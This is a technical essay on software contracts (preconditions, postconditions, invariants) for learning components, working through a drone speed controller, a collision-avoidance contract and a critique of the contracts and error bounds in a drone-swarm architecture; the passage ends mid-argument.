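# Contracts for learning systems: preconditions, postconditions and invariants that bound how an autonomous agent adapts

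## Contracts in software, and what changes when the component learns

A contract for a software component specifies what must hold before the component runs, what must hold afterwards, and what must hold at all times. Programmers have written such contracts since the 1980s, and engineers of cars, aircraft and other machines that combine software with moving parts later adopted the idea. In both fields the component normally stays as its makers left it, whereas a component that learns changes during use. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) analyses a swarm in which the neural network on board each drone changes every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a network that met its contract at take-off may violate it a minute later.

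### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposed "design by contract" in 1986. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with a courier service in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, since the client gets a fast delivery and the courier doesn't have to handle packages that are oversized, overweight or unpaid. A client who meets the listed conditions has no further obligations, which Meyer calls the No Hidden Clauses rule.

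In software, the client is the code that calls a routine (a named block of code that does one job), and the supplier is the routine. The precondition must hold when the call begins. If it does, the routine must make the postcondition true by the time it ends. For example, one of Meyer's routines adds a child to a node in a tree. Its precondition is that the new child exists, and its postcondition is that the node has one more child than before and that the new child has this node as its parent. A violated precondition is a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine. To keep these responsibilities separate, Meyer allows a condition to appear in the precondition or in the routine's own code, but never in both. This rule contradicts "defensive programming", the habit of checking everything everywhere, which Meyer thought self-defeating because every redundant check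 adds code that can go wrong.

The invariant belongs to an object, which is a bundle of data and the routines that work on it. It must hold as soon as the program has created the object, and every routine open to outside callers must leave it true if it was true on entry, though it may lapse while the routine runs. If callers have met their preconditions and the invariant still fails, the fault lies in the object's own code. Huisman points out in the lecture slides *Design by Contract* that if a caller has not met them, later routines may run on an object whose invariant is already false, and the original error is hard to find.

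### The Hoare triple

Software contracts build on an older logic. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation that textbooks now write as {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before program C starts, then Q is true when C finishes, though C may never finish.

Take a controller that reads the drone's speed v and a target speed r once a second, both in metres per second, and commands a change of 0.2(r − v) over the next second. The drone must never exceed 15 m/s. If the motors deliver exactly the change that the controller commands, the contract for one step is

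{0 ≤ v ≤ 15 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 15}  v := v + 0.2(r − v)  {0 ≤ v ≤ 15}

where ":=" means that v takes the value on the right. Hoare's axiom of assignment turns this into arithmetic: whatever is to be true of v afterwards must be true beforehand of the expression on the right. So the thing to show is that 0.8v + 0.2r lies between 0 and 15. It does, because it is a weighted average of two numbers that both lie there. A drone at 10 m/s with a target of 15 goes to 11.

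Under Hoare's rule of iteration, if one run of a piece of code preserves a property, any number of runs will preserve it too. That one line of arithmetic therefore covers the whole flight, as long as the targets stay in range.

Contracts also determine when one component can replace another. Hoare observed that a programmer may always swap a subroutine for another that satisfies the same criterion, and Meyer made this a rule for new versions of a routine. A new version may weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, but not the reverse. A new speed controller that accepts targets up to 20 m/s and still holds the drone under 15 m/s is therefore acceptable. One that works only for targets up to 10 m/s is not, because code written to the original contract may send it a target of 12 m/s, and whoever wrote that code may not know the controller has been replaced.

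### Assumptions about the physical world

A speed controller's environment includes the air, which nobody can require to meet a precondition. *Taming Dr. Frankenstein* (Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Damm and Passerone, 2012) applies contract-based design to cyber-physical systems, in which computers work together with mechanical, electrical or chemical processes. Contracts for these systems are usually assume-guarantee contracts, written as a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviours over time that fit the assumptions about the environment, and G is the set that fit the component's guarantee. A component with possible behaviours M satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, which means that everything the component does while the assumptions hold lies within the guarantee (*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, 2017). In an example from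 *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021), a component must produce outputs within [10, 11] if its inputs lie within [2, 3], so the contract doesn't restrict its output when an input is 5.

Meyer's replacement rule is called "refinement" in this setting. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) states it in terms of sets. The new contract's assumptions (A) must contain the old A, and its guarantees (G) must lie inside the old G.

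Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, define a contract more abstractly, as a set of correct implementations together with a set of legal environments. In their view, much of the practical value comes from writing down the legal environments. They trace recurrent failures between manufacturers and suppliers to incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing information about how neighbouring parts fail. The speed controller relies on one such condition, the assumption that the motors deliver exactly the commanded change. A tailwind that adds 1 m/s in a second takes a drone from 15 to 16 m/s even though the controller works correctly. The contract's writer can exclude such wind in A, or allow for it and lower the highest permitted target to 10 m/s, which keeps the speed within 15 m/s because 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 15.

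When several components have contracts, their assumptions can depend on each other. Suppose drone 1 guarantees to stay in its lane provided drone 2 stays in its own, and drone 2 guarantees the same in return. If both leave their lanes, neither has broken its contract. Kanno and colleagues call this circularity and prove that, for a given grouping of the agents, a set of such contracts avoids it exactly when two conditions hold. Each assumption about a neighbour must admit everything the neighbour's own specification allows. And if one draws an arrow from each group to every group whose assumptions it could physically violate, the arrows must not form a loop.

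### The same controller, learning

A learning version of this controller replaces the fixed 0.2 with a weight w, a number it adjusts from experience. This controller has only one weight, whereas a neural network, a function built from many multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps between them, may have thousands or billions. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, which here is "change speed by w(r − v)".

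In Meyer's terms the learning controller is an object. Its state is the weight, and it has two operations: "act", which applies the policy, and "learn", which changes the weight. The natural invariant is that the weight lies in a set I of values for which "act" meets its contract. One step now takes the speed to (1 − w)v + wr, and this stays between 0 and 15 for all permitted v and r exactly when 0 ≤ w ≤ 1. (With w = 2, a drone at rest and a target of 15, the next speed would be 30.) So I is the interval from 0 to 1, and the engineer has to establish the following:

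- the starting weight lies in I;
- for every weight in I, "act" meets its precondition and postcondition;
- for every weight in I and every piece of data that "learn" might receive, the new weight lies in I.

The first two are ordinary software engineering, but the last covers data that nobody has seen yet. Bychkov's general version of the added requirement is that the contract must hold both for the component as it stands and throughout the learning process. Each update in effect replaces the component with a new one that no engineer reviews.

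A standard learning rule for this controller compares the speed v′ after each step with the target and sets

w := w + η(r − v)(r − v′)

The weight grows if the drone still falls short of its target and shrinks if it overshoots. The learning rate, η, scales every change. With η at 0.01 and w starting at 0.2, a gentle flight from 10 towards 12 m/s takes the drone to 10.4 m/s, and the weight rises by 0.01 × 2 × 1.6 to 0.232. In still air, repeated steps of this size never push the weight past 1. If the drone instead starts from rest with a weight of 0.2 and a target of 15 m/s, it reaches 3 m/s, and the weight rises by 0.01 × 15 × 12 = 1.8, to 2.0. One second later the controller commands a change of 24 m/s, which takes the drone to 27 m/s. Every speed and target up to that last step was within the precondition, and tests using only gentle manoeuvres would never have revealed the fault.

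In still air, a smaller learning rate fixes this. The remaining gap r − v′ then equals (1 − w)(r − v), so the new weight is w + c(1 − w), with c = η(r − v)². The speed gap is at most 15, so c is at most 225η. If η is no larger than 1/225, about 0.0044, then c lies between 0 and 1, and the new weight lies between the old one and 1. "Learn" therefore preserves the invariant on any flight in still air, and by the rule of iteration, so does any number of updates. The proof concerns only the learning rule and requires no sample of the data.

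But it does depend on still air. Suppose η is 0.004 and the weight has reached 1. On a standing start into a headwind that slows it by 3 m/s, the drone reaches 12 m/s instead of 15, and the weight rises by 0.004 × 15 × 3 = 0.18. When the wind drops, the next standing start ends at 17.7 m/s. A fixed controller would have lost some speed during the gust and then carried on as before, but the learning controller keeps the increased weight and so breaks the limit in weather the contract allows. If A describes whole flights, the assume-guarantee form gives no protection here, because one forbidden gust puts the flight outside A and the contract then requires nothing of the component at any point in that flight.

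Meyer would let the designer choose between a demanding precondition ("call 'learn' only on data from calm air"), which makes the caller responsible, and a tolerant routine that copes with anything. The demanding version mostly doesn't work for "learn", because the data come from the world and no caller can guarantee what they contain. Either some other part of the drone has to measure the wind and withhold bad data, or "learn" has to preserve the invariant for all data. For critical applications, Huisman's slides recommend defensive programming, in which the implementation checks every precondition and falls back on an emergency solution. On this point, their advice suits a learning component better than Meyer's.

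The speed contract also has a gap unrelated to wind. A weight of 0 satisfies every clause, but a drone with that weight never leaves the ground. A contract that only sets limits needs a postcondition on performance as well, or learning can drift toward behavior that is harmless but useless without violating any clause.

### Measuring change in larger networks

Engineers treat a network's weights as one long vector and measure a change by its norm, usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. If only two weights change, by 0.3 and 0.4, the norm of the change is 0.5. Bychkov defines a swarm's weight drift between two moments as the largest such norm among its drones.

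The norm measures how far the weights have moved, but not how much the behaviour has changed. For a policy that chooses actions probabilistically, the usual measure of a change in behaviour is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. If a drone used to brake with probability 0.7 and hold its speed with probability 0.3, and those probabilities are now 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. A distance of 0 means the behaviour in that situation is identical, and a distance of 1 means the old and new policies have no actions in common there.

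The two measures are connected by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The speed command is w(r − v) and the speed gap r − v is at most 15, so the command's Lipschitz constant with respect to the weight is 15, and changing the weight by 0.02 changes the command by at most 0.3 m/s. If such a constant is known for a whole network, a limit on weight change also limits behavioural change, though a large constant makes the behavioural limit too loose to be of much use.

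### Three occasions to secure a contract

An engineer can secure the invariant by construction, by proof before use, or by checking during use. Construction means building "learn" so that it cannot move the weight outside the allowed set, here by setting any weight above 1 to 1 and any weight below 0 to 0. The headwind then can no longer make the weight violate the invariant. This method requires knowing the allowed set, which took a line of algebra for one weight but is a research problem for a real network.

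The 1/225 argument is a proof completed before use, so it requires no computation in flight. It is only as reliable as its assumption about the air.

Checking in use catches what the other two missed, but only if the checks are on and in the right place. According to Meyer, Eiffel monitored only preconditions by default, and monitoring was mainly for debugging. In Ada, a language common in safety-critical software, one widely used compiler leaves run-time checks of preconditions and postconditions off unless the programmer enables them. AdaCore's tutorial *Design by contracts* also shows that passing an array to a subprogram triggers the check on the whole array, but writing a single element does not. A learning rule that writes its weights one at a time could therefore escape the check. Meyer also noted that in a program running on several processors, a caller may find room in a queue, and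 another caller may fill it before the first one's item arrives. Similarly, if the weights are updated between a check and the next call of "act", the check is worthless. When a check fails, a program on a developer's machine can simply stop, but a drone at 15 m/s needs another controller ready to take over.

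## Writing the contract for a learning component

The speed controller's contract was easy to write because the controller has one weight and takes in only two speeds. For a larger network, the engineer has to answer five questions about every clause, roughly in this order:

1. Which object does the clause cover: a call to a software library or a whole training run, a trained model, a single update, or the agent's actions?
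2. Over which inputs must it hold?
3. Must it hold in every case, on average, or with a stated probability?
4. If it compares the network with a reference, is that the network before the latest update, or a version that someone approved?
5. How will anyone test it?

The most important choice is which object a clause constrains, because a clause about one object may imply little about another. A drone's contract could require that the training data lie between 0 and 1, that the trained network never command more than a certain speed, that each update change a weight by at most 0.01, or that the drone itself stay under 15 m/s. People on the ground care about the drone's actual speed, which is also the hardest to guarantee because it depends on everything else, including the wind.

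### Contracts on training code

Much of the published work on contracts for machine learning concerns training code. This code usually trains a neural network with a library such as Keras. One call adds a layer to the network, a call named "compile" sets how training measures error, and a call named "fit" runs the training. Whether an argument to "compile" is correct depends on the network's last layer, which an earlier call created. A conventional precondition can't express this dependency because it refers only to the arguments of its own call.

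*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called DL Contract. Its contracts can use "ML variables", which are quantities computed from the data, the network's architecture or the record of a training run. The developers of a deep learning library write a short function that computes such a variable and raises an error if the value is wrong, then attach the function to a library call. Users of the library don't have to change their own programs.

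One of their examples is a program meant to recognise handwritten digits. It has the wrong function in its last layer, the wrong measure of error, and pixel values that run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Ordinary Keras trained it for over five minutes without reporting a problem, and it reached an accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. The correct version reaches 99%. With the contracts attached, Keras stopped after 5 seconds and reported all three faults.

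The clause that caught the pixel values is a precondition of "fit" that requires the largest and smallest values in the data to differ by at most 2. A postcondition of "fit" checks for overfitting, where a network memorises its training data. It raises an exception if the error on held-back data rises from one pass through the data to the next while the error on the training data doesn't. Both clauses are rough. Data between 1,000 and 1,001 would satisfy the precondition, and one noisy pass can violate the postcondition.

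Ahmed and colleagues wrote 15 contracts and tested them on 272 faulty programs. The contracts caught 259 of these, but also raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct programs (7%), which the researchers attribute mostly to randomness in training. False alarms were much more common among correct programs based on code from Stack Overflow and GitHub (15 of 57) than in a benchmark of more uniform programs (3 of 188). Checking the contracts added about 15% to running time on average, but only 1 or 2% for programs that trained for more than twenty minutes. In a study with 20 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, nobody found any of the bugs in three faulty programs with ordinary Keras, but they found and fixed them with the contracts. This is less surprising given that the contracts' error messages include the fix.

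In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) examined 1,565 Stack Overflow posts about four machine-learning libraries to find out which conditions programmers break. They extracted 413 contracts from the accepted answers. The most common kind, at 28%, was a condition on a single argument. Another 16% required a certain order of calls only in some circumstances, and 15% concerned data types specific to machine learning. In 7% of cases, conditions on arguments and on call order depended on each other, as when choosing a certain classifier means that the program must rescale its data first.

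About 57% of the violations crashed the program, and 15% left it running but misbehaving. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, since people ask for help with problems they have noticed. The contracts that concerned program states, rather than the order of calls, were mostly preconditions. The contract for an agent that learns in use depends on the postconditions and invariants of its "learn" operation, so the collection offers little to copy.

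Several tools from 2025 and 2026 are meant to save programmers from writing these contracts by hand. TrainCheck, by Yuxuan Jiang and colleagues (2025), automatically infers training invariants and uses them to catch silent errors during the run, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026). In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a library call will accept an input. Across 183 calls, the classifiers were right more than 91% of the time. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes Centaur, which learns these input conditions as logical formulas, starting from a few valid inputs that a language model writes. These methods are useful for generating tests, but Molina and colleagues label an input by what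 happens when the call runs, so an input may count as valid even if the call returns nonsense without raising an error.

Other tools run the checks earlier or make them easier to run. *torchtest2* (2026) runs a set of sanity checks on a network with a single call. The tool in *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) checks contracts before training starts by analyzing the program and testing a sample of the data against them. It also records what each data preparation step guarantees about its output, much like assume-guarantee contracts in engineering.

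Contracts on training code leave two gaps for an agent that learns in use. Developers can switch DL Contract off in production to save time, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, but a drone that learns in flight is still training in production. The clauses also describe healthy training rather than safe behaviour. One of the 15 clauses requires a learning rate between 0.0000007 and 0.01. A rate of 0.009 passes, though it is about twice the highest safe rate for the speed controller in still air.

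### Inputs, strength and reference

A clause that begins "for every input" needs a description of the inputs. The speed controller's inputs are pairs of numbers between 0 and 15, but nobody can write a formula that describes all camera images with a tree in them. The engineer can instead state the clause in terms of distance and speed, and specify separately how accurately the network must estimate them. Or the clause can refer to a fixed collection of recorded images, which makes it easy to test but limits it to those images.

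A clause that must hold in every case is the strongest kind, and usually requires a proof. Trials are enough for a clause that must hold with a stated probability, though it often takes many. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations, a tester needs 2,995 successes in a row, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. The test situations must also resemble those the drone will meet, and the result applies only to the weights tested. A drone that updates its weights 50 times a second will replace them long before anyone can repeat the trials, so a probabilistic clause on the model must cover all the weights that learning may reach, or the engineer must stop the learning. A clause about an average is weaker still, since one crash hardly changes the average of a thousand flights.

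Whether small changes can add up depends on the reference value they are measured from. Suppose a clause limits each update to moving the speed controller's weight by at most 0.01. A hundred permitted updates can take the weight from its approved value of 0.2 to 1.2, which breaks the speed limit. If the clause instead keeps the weight within 0.2 of its approved value, the weight stays between 0 and 0.4 however many updates there are. However, the drone can then never learn a weight of 0.6, even if it would fly better with it.

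The approved version has to be a stored set of weights, because repeating the training may not reproduce it. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites an experiment in which all 1,000 pairs of networks ended up with different weights, although their training curves looked the same. The weights differed because computers round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. A model's results can also depend on the chip it runs on. Veit cites another test, which ran almost 88,000 models on five kinds of chip. On Apple's M4 Pro, 14.1% of them gave different results than on an Nvidia H200, compared with 0.2% on AMD's MI300X. A contract that an engineer checks on a workstation should therefore name the drone's chip and software version as well as the weights.

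### The drone swarm and its 22 contracts

Bychkov (2026), in *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, published in July, sets out the full design of the swarm that serves as the running example. It learns at three levels:

- Each drone adjusts its own controller by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two artificial neurons when both are active. This needs no error signal and no radio contact, so a drone that has lost touch with the others can still adapt.
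- Groups of drones learn to coordinate by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents adjust their policies towards whatever earned the group more reward. A graph neural network, which works on a set of points and the links between them, combines information from neighbouring drones.
- Meta-learning adjusts how the other levels learn, so that the swarm needs only a few learning steps when it meets a new situation. The swarm tries out candidate strategies in a simulated copy of itself before it uses them.

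The levels affect each other. The coordinating network receives an embedding of each drone, a list of numbers that depends on the drone's current weights, so changes in the weights may also change the group's decisions. The coordinator in turn sends each drone a signal that speeds up or slows down its Hebbian learning.

Bychkov attaches 22 contracts to six components: five to the planner, three to the behaviour tree (a fixed structure that decides which action to consider first), three to the graph network, six to the reinforcement learner, three to the Hebbian rule and two to meta-learning. One requires the behaviour tree to consider safety actions before mission actions, which an engineer can confirm once by reading a configuration file, but others restrict every update for as long as the swarm flies.

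The March 2026 paper by Bychkov picks out six contracts that determine how much learning at one level can disturb the others. In the table below, ‖·‖ is the norm, TV is the total variation distance, wᵢ(t) are the weights of drone i at time t, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the times between updates at the first two levels. Most of the right-hand sides of the inequalities are limits that the engineer chooses.

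| Contract | Formula | Plain meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-C1 | ‖wᵢ(t+τ₁) − wᵢ(t)‖ ≤ Δ_NP | No Hebbian update changes a drone's weights by more than a fixed amount | Compute the norm of each update before applying it |
| NP-C2 | y_safety(x, wᵢ(t)) = y_safety(x, wᵢ(0)) for all x in X_danger | In dangerous situations the safety output stays as it was at the start | Compare the weights behind that output, which Bychkov freezes, with a stored copy |
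| MARL-C1 | TV(π(t+τ₂), π(t)) ≤ Δ_π in every situation | No coordination update changes the probabilities of actions by more than a fixed amount | Bychkov inspects a setting of the learning algorithm; a direct comparison covers only sampled situations |
| GNN-C1 | ‖φ(w) − φ*(w)‖ ≤ ε_GNN whenever ‖w‖ ≤ W_max | The embeddings are close to ideal ones | No test is possible without a definition of the ideal |
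| ML-C1 | T_adapt ≤ T_critical | The swarm adapts to a new situation before a deadline | Time each adaptation |
| ML-C2 | E[K⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾] ≤ E[K⁽ⁿ⁾] | On average, each new situation takes no more learning steps than the one before | Count the steps over many comparable situations; one mission supplies too few |

NP-C1 and MARL-C1 use the previous state as their reference, while NP-C2 uses the initial weights. Bychkov labels ML-C1 a postcondition and the other five invariants. None of the six has a precondition, although the paper defines a contract as having one. They therefore contain no assumptions about wind, sensors or radio links.

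Nobody has yet tried these contracts on a swarm. Bychkov calculates the March paper's figures for swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones by putting typical values into formulas. Neither paper reports a simulation or a flight. The July paper schedules simulation for the next two years and flights with 10 to 30 drones for two to five years from now.

### Clauses that nobody can test

GNN-C1 is less precise than it looks. It compares φ, the encoder that turns a drone's weights into its embedding, with φ*, the same encoder without any approximation error, but the March paper gives no way to compute φ*. There may not even be a unique φ*, because an embedding is an internal code between two parts of the swarm. If an engineer swaps the first two numbers in every embedding and makes the matching swap in the network that reads them, the swarm behaves exactly as before, but the distance to any fixed φ* may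 change. The engineer could also declare the existing encoder ideal, which would make the error zero.

Veit proposes a test that exposes clauses like this. For each contract, the writer should be able to produce one implementation that satisfies it and another that violates it but passes ordinary tests, and the measuring procedure must distinguish the two. GNN-C1 fails this test because there is nothing to measure against. Veit also warns against copying a tolerance from the measured error of one implementation, since the contract then carries no information of its own. GNN-C1's limit has an even weaker basis. The March paper sets it at 0.05 and gives "Contract GNN-C1" as the justification.

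That number affects the paper's main result, an upper limit on how far the swarm's reward can fall below the best possible. For ten drones the limit is 47, when the best possible reward is about 100. If the encoder's error were 1 instead of 0.05, the same formula would give a limit of 104, which would rule out almost nothing because it is more than the best possible reward.

The July paper improves GNN-C1 by comparing the network's estimate of how much progress a group of drones will make on a task with an explicit formula. For searching an area A, the formula is 1 − e^(−sy/A), where y is the amount of drone effort and s is the area that one unit of effort scans. With 100 hectares to search, 2 hectares per unit and 50 units, the expected progress is 63%. A network that predicts 60% is off by 0.03, which anyone can check against a limit of 0.05. The formula is still a model, and Bychkov concedes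 that finding the right values for a real mission is difficult. The new clause also concerns a different quantity, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a swarm meets the condition behind the March calculation.

NP-C2 applies to all inputs in a set called X_danger, which the March paper never defines. If the set is empty, every network satisfies the clause. The July paper lists the responses the swarm must keep, including collision avoidance and emergency return to base, but it doesn't specify the situations that require them.

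### A contract for avoiding collisions

Suppose a customer asks that a drone "must still avoid collisions after learning". The customer cares about the drone's actions, so the contract should start with those and define danger. Say the drone flies straight towards an obstacle at speed v, decides ten times a second whether to brake, and can slow down or speed up by 5 m/s every second. It needs v²/10 metres to stop. If it must stay at least 2 metres away, it can stop in time as long as its true distance from the obstacle is at least v²/10 + 2 metres.

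Full braking preserves this condition, because each metre the drone covers also takes a metre off its stopping distance. If the drone speeds up for a tenth of a second instead, it covers 0.1v + 0.025 metres and gains 0.5 m/s. The condition then survives only if the distance beforehand was at least v²/10 + 0.2v + 2.05. Allowing for a range sensor that may be wrong by a metre, and rounding up, the drone is in danger whenever

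measured distance < 0.1v² + 0.2v + 3.1

which is 15.1 metres at 10 m/s and 28.6 metres at 15 m/s. The contract can now read as follows:

- Precondition: the obstacle stands still, the sensor's reading is current and within 1 metre of the truth, and the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s².
- Postcondition of "act": for every speed from 0 to 15 m/s and every measured distance in the danger zone, the command is full braking.
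- Invariant: the current weights are ones for which "act" meets that postcondition.
- Postcondition of "learn": the new weights satisfy the invariant, or the old weights stay in place.
- Performance: over 200 recorded routes, the average flight time is at most 10% longer than with the approved weights.

Hoare's rule of iteration implies that a drone that starts with enough room to stop will never come closer than 2 metres, whatever it learns. The formula defines the right answer, so the braking clause doesn't need an earlier version of the network as a reference. A clause that only required the same response as before would also preserve any mistake the drone made at the start. The performance clause rules out a drone that brakes all the time, which would satisfy every other clause.

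Writing out the precondition also shows that the contract needs a separate clause for other drones. Two drones flying at each other at 15 m/s need 45 metres between them to stop, but this contract doesn't make them brake until they are 28.6 metres apart.

The parts of the precondition need different kinds of evidence. Schuler's *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a plan for a doctoral project that has no results yet, separates properties that a program can check during operation from those that need statistical tests or past data. The drone can check the age of a sensor reading from its timestamp, but it needs a second sensor to check in flight that the reading is accurate to within a metre. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the 1-metre limit becomes a claim about another learned component, and the engineer has to retest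 it whenever that network changes.

To check a test of the braking clause, the engineer can follow Veit's advice and deliberately build a faulty controller that always brakes at 15.1 metres. It behaves correctly at speeds up to 10 m/s and would pass a low-speed flight test, but at 15 m/s it would hit the obstacle at about 8.6 m/s. If this controller passes the test, the test is too weak. Even a good test only samples the danger zone, though, and a network can respond correctly at every sampled point and wrongly in between. To establish the clause for every point, the engineer needs either a proof about the network or ordinary code that applies the braking formula and overrides the network.

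## Limiting how far the weights may move

An engineer who can't check every new set of weights can still limit how far each set may differ from the last. This limit is easy to enforce because the drone needs only the old weights and the proposed ones. It is harder to work out what the limit implies for the drone's behaviour, and for the swarm it implies less than the published figures suggest.

### Clamping each update

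In Bychkov's March paper, contract NP-C1 limits every Hebbian update to a norm of 0.0001. The drone meets the contract by clamping. If an update's norm exceeds the limit, the drone multiplies the whole update by the limit divided by the norm, which shortens the update without changing its direction. For example, an update of (0.0003, 0.0004) has a norm of 0.0005, so the drone multiplies it by 0.2 and applies (0.00006, 0.00008).

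Applying the same limit to each weight separately would let the weight vector move further than NP-C1 allows. If a controller has 10,000 weights and each may change by 0.0001, the whole vector can move by 0.01, 100 times the NP-C1 limit.

How much clamping matters depends on how large the updates would otherwise be. The Hebbian rule is

w := w + ησ(αx⊙y + βx + γy + δw)

Here x and y list the activity of the neurons at the two ends of the connections, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Bychkov assumes that each list has a norm of at most 1. The signal from the coordinating level, σ, is at most 1.5, and the learning rate η is 0.001. With α = 0.5 and β = γ = 0.1, the first three terms add up to at most 0.7. The last term pulls the weights towards zero because δ is −0.01, and it contributes at most 0.71 if the weights' norm is at most 71. The largest possible update is therefore 0.001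 × 1.5 × 1.41, or about 0.0021, and clamping can shorten it by a factor of 21.

The engineer could keep updates within the same limit without clamping by lowering the learning rate to about 0.000047. That would slow every update, including the small ones that clamping leaves alone. But if most updates exceed the limit, clamping makes the drone take steps of a fixed length, and weak evidence moves the weights as far as strong evidence does.

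### From weights to behaviour

Changes in a drone's weights reach the coordination policy through the drone's embedding. Bychkov takes 5 as the Lipschitz constant from weights to embedding and 3 as the constant from embedding to policy. Multiplying through gives a limit at each stage:

| | Weights | Embedding | Policy (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clamped update | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
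| One coordination cycle (100 clamped updates, 2 seconds) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| One coordination cycle without clamping | 0.21 | 1.06 | 3.2 |

For these values, the paper's Theorem 2 gives an upper bound of 0.05 on the total variation distance with clamping. Without clamping, the bound is 3.2, which gives no information about the policy because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

The table depends entirely on the two constants, which Bychkov describes as typical values or estimates rather than measurements of a particular network. If the true constant from embedding to policy were 30 instead of 3, the 0.15 would become 1.5. An engineer has to compute an upper limit on each constant for the actual network, which is a separate problem.

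Bychkov's July paper uses the same chain to connect NP-C1 with MARL-C1, the contract that limits how much the coordination policy may change. It requires the effect of one Hebbian update, here 0.0015, to stay below MARL-C1's limit. But in the March version, MARL-C1 compares policies a cycle apart, and a cycle contains 100 updates. With a limit of 0.05, each update passes the test, but together they may change the policy by 0.15. To keep the total under 0.05, the engineer would have to lower the step limit to about 0.000033. Even that does not account for the coordinator's own learning, which changes the same policy.

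### Small steps add up

A drone that updates its weights 50 times a second makes 180,000 updates an hour. If each update moves the weights by 0.0001 in the same direction, they end up a distance of 18 from where they started. If the directions are random and independent, the typical distance is only about 0.04, because most of the movement cancels out.

The chain of Lipschitz constants stops being useful well before an hour is up. A weight change of 0.067, multiplied by 15, allows a policy change of 1, and the weights can move that far in about 13 seconds if every step points in the same direction. After that, NP-C1 alone doesn't rule out a policy that shares no actions with the original.

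Bychkov expects the real drift to be much smaller than the worst case because successive updates are correlated and can partly cancel. But correlation often increases drift. A drone that flies into a steady wind for ten minutes keeps receiving similar data, so its updates are likely to point in similar directions. This is also when one would most want it to adapt.

The decay term δw puts a limit on the total. Bychkov's Lemma 1 is meant to establish this, but its proof shows only that the norm tends to shrink when it is somewhat above 70. The paper then adopts 71 as a limit and concedes that this number is "a convenient constructive constant". A shorter argument gives a firm result. Let k = ησ|δ|, which is at most 0.000015, and collect the terms of the Hebbian rule that contain w:

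new w = (1 − k)w + kv, where v = (αx⊙y + βx + γy)/|δ|

The norm of v is at most 0.7/0.01 = 70. The new weight vector is a weighted average of w and v, so if the old weights have a norm of at most 70, the new ones do too. By Hoare's rule of iteration, this bound holds after any number of updates. The same reasoning showed that the fixed speed controller stays under 15 m/s. The argument only works if k is at most 1, which allows learning rates up to about 66, whereas Lemma 1 requires a rate below 0.0045.

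The result also holds when the drone clamps the update. Shortening an update by a factor c replaces k with ck, and the new vector is still a weighted average of w and v. This works only if the drone rescales the whole update. If it limits each weight's change separately, the weights no longer move straight towards v, and their norm can rise above 70.

The decay limit is very loose. Two weight vectors of norm 70 can be 140 apart, and clamped steps need almost eight hours to cover that distance. On any shorter flight, counting the steps gives a tighter limit. Bychkov illustrates the need for decay with a drone whose weights reach a norm of 350 after 10,000 seconds, but that drone has neither decay nor clamping. With clamping alone, its weights could have moved by at most 50 in that time.

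A third option is to limit the distance from the approved weights. If an update would take the weights further than a radius R from them, the drone moves the result back to the edge of the allowed ball. This projection limits the total change in the weights however long the flight lasts. But with the swarm's constants, keeping the policy change under 0.15 requires a radius of 0.01, and steps in the same direction use that up in a single two-second cycle. A radius of 1 would leave more room for learning, but it would raise the theoretical limit on policy change to 15, which is too loose to restrict the policy.

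Choosing a different radius can't fix this, because the constants are too large. Bychkov recommends spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of a network can magnify its input. The alternative is to skip the chain and prove the required behaviour directly for a whole region of weights.

### The bound on the swarm's total error

Theorem 1 in the March paper bounds lost reward by the sum of three terms. For ten drones, these are 0.3 for the direct effect of a Hebbian update, 40.9 for the effect of drifting embeddings on coordination, and 6.0 for meta-learning, for a total of 47.2.

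The coordination term is by far the largest. It equals 2 × H × R × (policy change), where H is a horizon of 10 steps and R is the largest reward per step, 1. The policy change comes from the formula

3 × (4 × √N × 0.05 + 0.05)

The 3 is again the policy's Lipschitz constant, the 4 is the graph network's, and N is the number of drones whose drifting embeddings the network combines. The first 0.05 is the drift per cycle, and the second 0.05 is the encoder error that GNN-C1 allows. For ten drones, this comes to 3 × 0.682, about 2.05.

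A policy can't change by 2.05 when the maximum is 1. With 1 in its place, the coordination term is 20, which is simply the difference between earning 1 in each of ten steps and earning −1 in each of them. Any two policies satisfy that limit, including a perfect one and the worst one imaginable. The paper's figure of 40.9 is twice as large, so it gives no information about the swarm, and larger swarms fare worse:

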